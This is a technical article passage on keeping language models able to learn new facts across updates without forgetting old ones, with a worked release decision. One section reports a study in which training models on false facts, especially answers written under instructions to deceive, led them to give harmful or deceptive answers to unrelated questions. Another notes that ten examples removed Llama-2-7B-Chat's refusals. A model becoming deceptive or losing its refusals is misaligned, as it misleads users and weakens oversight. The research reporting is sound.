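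When the researchers mixed all eight languages from the start, the three models they tested still lost plasticity, so the loss does not require sudden changes in the training text. With mixed languages, it took 475 billion tokens for the 27-million-weight model to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at its first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn.

The cause of the decline in learning remains unclear. In many of the models, weights grew, units in the feed-forward layers became nearly inactive, and attention heads spread their attention almost evenly or fixed it on very few tokens. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units in one layer were nearly inactive. But none of these changes matched the decline in every model. For example, the average weight in the 106-million-weight model shrank for twelve cycles while the model got worse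 at learning.

### Stronger weight decay in pretraining

If growing weights do contribute, restraining them during the original training might help. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

θ ← θ − γλθ

Here γ is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. Weights stay large only if training on the text keeps reinforcing them. With γ = 0.001 and the usual λ of 0.1, a weight that is never reinforced would keep 90% of its size after 1,000 steps. With λ = 1, it would keep 37%.

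In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion weights with different values of the weight decay setting λ, then fine-tuned each one on tasks such as reasoning, common sense and refusing harmful requests. The best λ for later learning was always above 0.1. On the reasoning tasks, it was 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per weight and 0.3 for a model trained on 140.

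For the last model, raising λ increased the loss on held-out text from 2.609 at λ = 0.1 to 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. Compared with λ = 0.1, perplexity was about 1% and 10% higher. Yet the two models with higher λ performed better after fine-tuning, so a developer who chose λ by the loss at the end of pretraining would have picked the model that was hardest to adapt.

Han and colleagues did not measure how much each model forgot during fine-tuning, and left the effect on stability to future work. They found that stronger decay narrowed the gap between a model's loss on its training text and on unseen text, which they interpret as less overfitting and more forgetting of individual training examples. That could harm factual knowledge, because a fact that appears only a few times in the training text has to be memorised from those few examples. The best λ also fell as training got longer,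 so the benefit might be much smaller for the many current models trained on thousands of tokens per weight.

### Partly resetting the weights

Weight decay has to be chosen before pretraining. Once a model is trained, its owner could instead partly undo that training. A full reset restores plasticity but erases everything the model knows. *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that aims to make the smallest change to each weight matrix that leaves it suited to further learning.

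A weight matrix stretches its input in some directions and squashes it in others. If training has squashed a direction to almost nothing, information along it hardly reaches later layers. FIRE replaces each matrix W with the closest one that does neither:

W̃ = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

For example, a matrix that doubles one input and multiplies another by 0.1 becomes one that passes both through unchanged. The sum of the squared changes is (2 − 1)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.81. The method preserves any rotation in the original matrix, so it can keep more old knowledge than a random restart. The program approximates the result in about five rounds of matrix multiplication, which adds less than 1% to training time.

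The researchers trained a language model with about 100 million weights on Wikipedia text, then on a mixture of that text and a larger web collection. The longer the first stage lasted, the worse the model did in the second. FIRE largely removed this penalty. A full reset did worse than no reset at all, so for this language model the loss of knowledge outweighed the gain in plasticity.

This result provides little evidence about stability in an ordinary update, because the old text stayed in the second training mix and the model could relearn anything the reset had damaged. The researchers name their assumption that old data is available as their main limitation. A finished model whose owner lacks the original data could not relearn the damaged knowledge this way, and setting every stretch to the same size is a large change for layers that store facts. Until someone tests FIRE on factual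 recall, it looks more suitable before a long retraining run with plenty of old text than before a monthly update.

### Training in chronological order

The order of the training text also affects how easily a model's facts can change. Zhao and Zhu generated biographies of 25,000 invented people, each with 1,000 dated records from 2000 to 2024. Each person kept the same birthday but changed employer about ten times. They trained one set of models on each person's records in chronological order and another on the same records shuffled, using more people for larger models. They then used LoRA to change a known fact or add a fact about a new person, and counted the steps until the new answer became more probable than the model's previous top answer.

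Models trained in chronological order needed 27% to 58% fewer steps. The reduction appeared with and without dates in the text, with different optimisers, and with full fine-tuning.

A model trained on records in chronological order gains little from connecting a fact with its year. In that order, a person's values stayed the same from one record to the next about 99% of the time, compared with about 20% after shuffling. The model can therefore predict well by repeating the latest answer and replacing it when the text changes. In shuffled records, several employers for the same person appear close together, so the model has to use the year to tell them apart.

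Zhao and Zhu summarise the number of steps, N, in a formula:

N ≈ D / (η · A · ‖g‖₁)

D is the gap in log probability between the old answer and the new one before the update. ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradients of the new answer's loss over all the trained weights. The optimiser, Adam, moves every weight by about η in its first step, whatever the size of the gradient, so that step closes about η · ‖g‖₁ of the gap. The constant A, fitted at 1.27, accounts for later steps closing the gap faster than the first.

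For the largest models, with 682 million weights and no dates in the text, the gap was 1.10 times as wide after chronological training as after shuffled training, but the slopes added up to 2.40 times as much. The shuffled model needed a median of 118 steps to replace a fact, so the formula predicts 118 × 1.10 / 2.40 = 54 steps for the chronological model, close to the actual 49. The formula is less accurate for the smallest models trained with dates, where it predicts 37 steps and the actual figure was 53. This is partly because shuffled models speed up more during an update, which a single constant cannot capture. In both cases, the chronological models learned faster because their slopes were steeper, sometimes despite a wider gap.

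This speed comes with poor recall of earlier years, as the dated questions showed. Zhao and Zhu therefore shuffled the dated records from before 2021, kept the later ones in order, and removed half of the later dates. The resulting model could answer questions about both the past and the present. Compared with a model trained on the same records fully shuffled, it needed 16% to 44% fewer steps for an update and forgot 5% to 57% less about other people.

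The mixed order also made knowledge editing less harmful. With AlphaEdit, the share of other people's facts that changed by mistake fell from 3.2% to 1.2%. Edits more often damaged facts about the edited person's own past, the same kind of error as naming Starmer as prime minister in 2023. After MEMIT changed someone's current details, 14.8% of answers about that person's earlier years also changed in the mixed-order model, compared with 22.1% in the shuffled model. With ROME, the figure was about 80% in both.

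The mixed order also worked for software. The researchers made up 25,000 programming tools whose details changed from version to version. When a question didn't mention a version, a model trained in the mixed order gave the latest detail 98% of the time, compared with 26% for the shuffled model.

### Reordering facts in a finished model

Few model owners can repeat pretraining with the data in a new order, so Zhao and Zhu also tried a short extra training stage on Gemma-2-9B-it. Its 140 million tokens consisted of recent facts without dates in chronological order, older facts with dates in random order, and ordinary web text. The facts came from KairosQA, the benchmark with a separate answer for each year. Accuracy rose from 42% to 98% on current answers and from 40% to 99% on past years. Replacing a fact in the original model took 1.3 times as many steps as it did after the extra stage.

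Those accuracy figures cover facts that the extra stage taught directly. For KairosQA facts left out of the replay, the model lost about 25% of the past-year answers it had previously got right. The loss was about the same when the researchers shuffled the whole stage, so chronological order did not cause it. Accuracy on CounterFact facts, also left out of the replay, barely changed (89.0% before and 88.9% after), and scores on three general benchmarks fell by at most 1.1 points.

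So replay protected only the facts it contained, and among the others, those that resembled the training questions were most at risk. The toy memory predicts this, because a question about one football club's coach in 2019 has a key close to that of a question about another club's coach. General benchmarks would have missed this loss. An owner who updates facts about coaches should replay old facts about many other coaches and test some that the replay leaves out.

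Saving a few dozen steps per fact is also a small benefit for an extra training stage, unless many updates follow. The lower rate of forgetting may matter more than the speed. A model whose old answers are easy to replace would presumably also learn false answers easily, since the step formula doesn't depend on whether the new answer is true.

### Consolidating between updates

Another way to keep a model able to learn is to move recent knowledge into more permanent weights before new training overwrites it. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this in a separate phase when the model receives little or no new text. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the method as a way for models to keep learning new facts without a fixed knowledge cutoff.

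The model has a chain of feed-forward blocks that change at different rates. For example, one block might change every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. The fast block learns quickly and soon loses what it learned. Before each of its changes, the model consolidates:

1. The program calculates the fast block's next update but does not apply it yet.
2. It adds a small low-rank part to the slower block and freezes everything else. It then trains the new part so that the model, with the update in place, still gives the outputs it gave before.
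3. It applies the update and clears any small parts that earlier rounds had added to the fast block, which frees them for reuse.

The second step is a form of distillation, with the model's earlier state as the teacher. The researchers found that matching the teacher's probabilities was not enough, because the student had the knowledge but used it poorly. They therefore added reinforcement learning, which rewards the student for continuing a passage as the teacher did.

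In a second phase, called dreaming, the model generates its own training data. Separate copies of the model train on different pieces of this data, and the model receives a reward for pieces that improve a copy's performance. Repeated self-training of this kind can cause catastrophic forgetting, which is one reason consolidation comes first.

Behrouz and colleagues tested consolidation without dreaming on three text-classification datasets, using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights and adding new categories over time. The method outperformed elastic weight consolidation and a version of the same network without the sleep phase. However, adding categories is quite different from replacing an outdated fact, because the old categories remain correct.

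The design must still balance stability against plasticity when setting how often the slowest block changes. If the block changes rarely, its memory lasts longer but is less adaptable. The design's capacity is also limited, because the researchers suggest building the extra parts into the model from the start and switching them on as needed. A long enough series of updates would use them all.

O'Neill and colleagues froze the old weights and added new low-rank parts to teach their twenty facts, but this did not prevent forgetting. The sleep method also guards against forgetting with a router that selects which parts to use for each input and a training target that directly penalises changes in the model's answers. Like other such penalties, this target could preserve an outdated answer if the model still gives it when the sleep phase begins.

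## Checking what was lost before accepting an update

A wrong answer after an update can mean that training has erased the fact, or that the weights still hold it but the question no longer brings it out. Both cases count against stability because users get a wrong answer either way. However, a little further training can often restore a fact the weights still hold, while the owner has to teach an erased fact again. An update can also hide an outdated answer without erasing it, and that answer may come back later.

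### Erased or out of reach

In 2024, Suhas Kotha and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning biases a language model towards its newest abilities without removing the older ones. Their evidence came from synthetic data and small transformers. In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Yang and colleagues looked for the same effect in models with up to 13 billion weights, trained on a series of tasks. Given a question about whether one sentence followed from another, one model output "Health and Wellness", a label from a later task, sorting texts by topic.

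For each old task, researchers took 100 questions that a model had stopped answering correctly and searched for a meaningless string of tokens to add to each one. With the right string, the models answered over 90% of the questions correctly again. This is weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than it sounds, because the search ran separately for every question and aimed at the correct answer or the opening of a correct explanation, and some of the tasks have only two or three possible answers. Running the same search on questions the model never got right would show how many correct answers the strings can produce without surviving knowledge.

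An owner has several simpler tests, each of which can also mislead:

| Test | Sign that the fact survives | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in several wordings, chosen before the update | Some wordings get the right answer | Lucky guesses |
| Compare the old answer's probability with those of similar answers | The old answer still leads | The answer is common or easy to guess |
| Train a new readout (a small classifier) on the frozen model's internal vectors | It gives the right answer for facts it was not trained on | The readout has learned the task itself |
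| Briefly retrain a copy of the model on other old facts | Facts left out of the retraining return | The retraining has taught the model to guess better |

The correct answer's rank among similar answers is more informative than its probability alone. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, the new answers all came from one half of the possible answers. A small transformer's recall of old facts from the other half fell as low as 12%, but for 86% of those facts, the correct answer still ranked first within its half. When the model got one of these facts wrong, it had ranked a newly favoured answer above the correct one. An owner can run a similar test by excluding the answers that appeared often in the update's text and checking which of the remaining answers ranks first.

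Raw probability is harder to interpret, because later training on similar statements can prop it up, as it may have done for the forgotten facts in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*

Ordinary accuracy can also understate what the base model knew. OLMo 2 1B initially got 54 of 422 old facts wrong, but for 47 of those it already ranked the correct answer above every other possible answer, and only continuations that weren't answers ranked higher. Early in fine-tuning on unrelated new facts, accuracy on the old facts rose from 87% to about 93%. Every newly correct answer was one of the 47, so the model had learned to respond with an answer rather than learned the facts themselves.

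### Retraining on other old facts

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used the retraining test on invented biographies, whose details a model cannot guess. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps, and later rose to about 20%.

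At each stage, they retrained a copy of the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The copy made at the end of training on the new people still scored 96%. The retraining data contained none of the tested answers, so nearly all of that knowledge must have survived. The measured recovery may be slightly too low, because the test after retraining required the whole answer to match, while the earlier tests checked only the first token.

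Half of the old questions is a lot of data to retrain on, but much less can sometimes work. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that made it obey every request, and its rate of resisting harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals raised the rate to about 99%. But refusing is one general behaviour, and thousands of separate facts may be harder to recover.

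*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* shows the limit of replay in a smaller experiment on a simple associative memory. The researchers replayed 16 of 128 old facts throughout training and tested facts they had left out. Replay raised the lowest recall of these facts from 17% to 50%, but their final recall only from 54% to 62%. It counteracted a shift common to all the old facts but could not repair damage specific to each one.

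With real facts, the owner also needs a control for guessing. Let r be the share of lost facts that return after retraining, and r₀ the share of facts the base model never knew that become correct after the same retraining. If the two groups are equally easy to guess, the share of lost facts that had survived is about

h = (r − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

For example, if 70% of the lost facts return and 10% of the never-known facts become correct, h is 67%. The lost facts may be easier to guess than the never-known ones, which would make h too high.

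Knowledge that a model retains but no longer expresses can still disappear with further training. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing sequences that used the omitted rules, but when given such a sequence, they could still interpret it and predict what came next. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar delay.

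The time until a model stopped using a rule was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until its internal representation of the rule deteriorated was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the rate should therefore double the time until the model stops using the rule and quadruple the time until the representation deteriorates. If the model also needs twice as many steps to learn the same material, it finishes half as far toward losing the representation. Nobody has tested this calculation on factual updates, but it is a reason to repair hidden losses before the next update.

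### The same formulas at three places in the model

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, found that estimates of forgetting depend heavily on where in the model one measures it. They divide a model into a backbone, which turns the input into an internal vector, and a head, the final layer that turns this vector into scores for the possible answers. They trained language models on 5 to 15 classification tasks in sequence, such as identifying what a bank customer wants, and measured performance in three ways:

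- **Trained head:** the accuracy of the model as it stands.
- **Fresh probe:** the accuracy of a new linear classifier trained on the frozen backbone's vectors.
- **Internal representation:** how well the vectors form groups that match the correct labels, with no trained classifier.

For each, they calculated backward transfer and a form of forward transfer that measures plasticity as the gain on a task from training on it. These are the correlations between the two:

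| Where measured | Apparent forgetting | Mean correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head | Severe | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.43 |
| Fresh probe | Almost none | −0.19 | −0.62 to 0.65 |
| Internal representation | In between | −0.74 | −0.93 to −0.43 |

The trade-off is therefore consistent in the models' internal representations, though not in their answers. On one set of customer questions, for example, LoRA changed the representation of old tasks less than full fine-tuning (a loss of 1.9 points versus 3.7), but it gained less on new tasks (2.7 points versus 6.1). Measured at the trained head, both methods appeared to forget almost everything.

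The average correlation of −0.74 needs careful interpretation because both formulas contain the score just after the model learned a task. One formula subtracts this score and the other adds it, which makes the correlation more negative. If the three scores in the formulas varied independently and by equal amounts, this overlap alone would produce a correlation of −0.5. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and rely on comparing the three places, since it is the same in each. The 150 correlations behind the average also come from only ten models, measured with different grouping methods and scores.

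The probe's high score on old tasks doesn't prove that the model remembered its training. Training a model on a task raised the probe's score on that task by less than 5 points on average, so the score was almost as high before the model had learned the task.

Retraining the model's own output head gives better evidence of what was lost. After the last task, Kim and colleagues froze the backbone and retrained only the head, using examples of each old task. They compared the result with a model trained on all the tasks together, which scored 96.4%.

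| Training method | Accuracy as trained | After retraining the head | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 11.1% | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| L2KD | 40.7% | 95.6% | 98.5% |
| LAMOL_KD | 40.6% | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| PCLL | 41.6% | 94.5% | 96.6% |

For the last three methods, which use replay or distillation, most of the apparent forgetting came from a mismatch between the head and the backbone. Retraining the head before the model had trained on a task gave scores 71 to 76 points lower on average than retraining it afterwards, so for these methods the recovered accuracy mostly reflects what the model had learned. There were exceptions, including one run with a difference of only 5 points.

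Plain fine-tuning did more lasting damage. On one set of tasks that required identifying how two named things are related, its models still scored about 44 points below jointly trained models, even with a new head. On another set of the same type, almost no gap remained.

The researchers adapted the head separately for each task, so these scores do not describe a model ready for use. In a more realistic version, they retrained the head once on about one example per class. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B by 23.8 points on average.

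All of these are classification tasks, so applying the results to factual recall is an inference. A classifier chooses among a fixed set of labels. A new head can learn each label from some examples and apply it to others, but there are no other examples from which it could learn Sunak's birthplace. The closest evidence for facts is the OLMo experiment, in which the researchers removed one direction from each weight update. After the model learned facts about real products, its recall of old facts fell from 87% to 55%. Removing the directions raised it to 79%, while removing random directions of the same size had no effect. This helps diagnose the loss by showing that much of it was recoverable, but the repair also reduced recall of the new facts from 100% to 66%.

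### Losses during training

Testing only after training can also miss a large temporary loss of accuracy. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested image classifiers after every training step instead of only at the end of each task. When a new task began, accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply and then partly recovered, a pattern they called the stability gap.

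It occurred even with replay, elastic penalties and distillation, because these protections are weak at first. Replay has little effect until the model has drifted, and a penalty on changes to the weights or outputs is zero until they change.

To capture the dip, De Lange and colleagues take the lowest accuracy on each old task since the model finished learning it, and average these minimums. Call the result M. After k tasks, worst-case accuracy is

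WC = (1/k) · accuracy on the current task + (1 − 1/k) · M

In a sequence of 20 image tasks with replay, average accuracy at the end was 32.9%, but worst-case accuracy was 4.1%. Testing every 1,000 steps instead of every step would have given a worst-case accuracy of 7.1%. Different tasks can reach their minimums at different times, so the model may never have been as bad on all of them at once as their minimums suggest.

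For a single factual update, we can treat the unchanged facts as the old task and the changed facts as the current one. Suppose accuracy on the unchanged facts falls from 97% to 40% during training and then recovers to 93%, while the model learns 70% of the changed facts. The average of the two final accuracies is 81.5%. Worst-case accuracy, which averages in the 40% low point instead of the final 93%, is 55%.

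The gap grows when tasks differ more. De Lange and colleagues trained a classifier on digits rotated by a further 10 or 80 degrees for each new task. Compared with the smaller rotation, the larger one lowered final average accuracy by 6.6 points and M by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%. Harun and Kanan also found the gap in large pretrained image classifiers. They narrowed it by reducing the initial loss on new classes and limiting how much the network could change, and their method needed about a seventeenth as many updates as joint training.

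If the owner trains a copy and releases only the finished model, users never see a temporary drop in recall of old facts, but the drop still matters for deciding when to stop training. In one OLMo run on invented people, the model recalled 28% of old facts after 80 steps and had learned only 3% of the new ones. After 400 steps, it recalled 38% of the old facts and had learned 90% of the new ones. Someone who stopped at step 80 to limit forgetting would have released a model that was worse on both old and new facts. The owner should therefore test a few hundred unchanged facts at regular intervals, especially early on, and compare several saved versions. If the model keeps learning while it serves users, its worst-case accuracy also matters because users are exposed to the drop.

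### Side effects on behaviour

An update can also change how a model behaves on unrelated questions. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model against its beliefs, meaning what its internal state represents as true, makes it misaligned. They measured misalignment by the share of answers to unrelated questions that were harmful, deceptive or otherwise concerning.

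Researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The less plausible the answers were to the original model, the more misaligned it became after training. For mathematics, the share of misaligned answers was 4% after training on mildly wrong solutions and over 60% after training on the most absurd ones.

Then they changed one fact at a time, using twelve facts that the model firmly believed, such as the result of the Brexit referendum. For each fact, they had a model write answers under three kinds of instruction and removed the instructions before training:

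- **True.** The answers stated the real outcome, that Leave won. Misalignment stayed at its usual low rate, so training repeatedly on one subject was not enough to cause it.
- **Instructed-false.** The instructions were to answer as if Remain had won and never admit that this was false. The trained models often became misaligned. The more strongly a model still represented the true fact internally, the more misaligned it was, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two sets of test questions.
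- **Immersive-false.** The instructions described a coherent world in which Remain had won, including what followed from it. The models took on the false fact more fully and were less misaligned than the instructed-false ones for 11 of the 12 facts.

The usual checks would have missed the problem. Two content filters flagged at most about 2% of any false-fact dataset as harmful. In the two cases where the researchers tested general knowledge, MMLU scores stayed within about a point of the original, although the instructed-false models were worse at following instructions.

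The two false conditions may differ in more than belief. The instructed-false answers came from a model told to deceive, and their wording may have introduced some deceptive tone into the training data. The correlation across facts supports the explanation based on belief but does not rule out an effect of wording.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test true updates that contradict a model's earlier knowledge, although they argue that such updates are no different, for that model, from false ones. The facts in their true condition repeated what the model had already learned, and they excluded events after its training cutoff because it had learned nothing for them to contradict. A real change should also be easier for a model to accept than their false facts. The claim that Remain won the 2016 Brexit referendum contradicts almost everything in a model's training data about British politics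 since then, whereas Starmer's appointment as prime minister is compatible with Sunak having held the office in 2023.

True updates are therefore probably less risky, especially when they add new facts. When they change an existing fact, a sensible precaution is to train on text that explains when and why the answer changed, instead of bare assertions. The owner should test whether the new answer has replaced the old one, as well as whether the model can recall it. In the experiments with wrong answers, the models gave those answers to open-ended questions but still tended to choose the true ones in multiple-choice questions. If an updated model writes "Starmer" but chooses "Sunak" when offered both, it has learned to produce the new answer without fully replacing the old one.

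### A worked decision

Suppose an owner has test questions on 2,000 unchanged facts, 400 updated facts and 200 new ones. The base model gets 97% of the unchanged facts right on a retest and none of the changed ones. According to usage records, 90% of users' factual questions concern unchanged facts, 6% updated facts and 4% new ones. The owner sets the minimums below before training, so that a good result in either retention or learning does not lead them to relax the standard for the other.

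| | Minimum | No update | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged facts correct | 94% | 97% | 88% | 95% |
| Updated facts correct | 60% | 0% | 74% | 68% |
| New facts correct | 60% | 0% | 78% | 71% |
| Correct, weighted by use | Above 87.3% | 87.3% | 86.8% | 92.4% |

Attempt A learns the most, but it fails the minimum for unchanged facts and would give users slightly fewer correct answers than keeping the base model, so the owner rejects it.

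Attempt A lost 210 of the unchanged facts and gained 30. The owner retrains a copy of the updated model on 300 other old facts, and the copy then answers 150 of the 210 correctly. It also correctly answers 5% of a set of facts the model never knew. The formula above gives h = (0.71 − 0.05)/0.95, so the updated model still stored about 70% of the lost facts but could not recall them. Of the 60 that the copy still gets wrong, 38 are about former holders of offices that changed hands in the update.

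The owner decides to retune because most of the loss looks recoverable, so a moderate amount of replay should help. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend working on a classifier's head if retraining it closes the gap, and otherwise protecting the backbone with replay or another method. For attempt B, the owner returns to the base weights, adds general old text and dated questions about other former office-holders to the training data, and lowers the learning rate.

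With 2,000 questions, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about 1 point, so attempt B is only just above the minimum for unchanged facts. The margins are about 5 points for updated facts and 6 for new ones, and both scores are comfortably above their minimums. The owner then runs a reserve set of questions not used in the retuning, because repeated adjustments can fit a model to its test. The final checks cover refusals, instruction-following, answers to unrelated questions about harmful behaviour, and whether open and multiple-choice answers agree.

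If attempt B passes, the owner releases it and keeps the base weights, so that rolling back takes minutes if users find a problem. If attempt B fails and further attempts also fail, the owner keeps the base model and supplies the changed facts through retrieval.

The owner should compare the next month's update with the original base model as well as with attempt B. A fall from 97% to 94% is a loss of about 3%, which may be acceptable once. If every monthly update lost another 3% of what remained, the model would keep only about 69% of those facts after a year, even though each update passed its own test.
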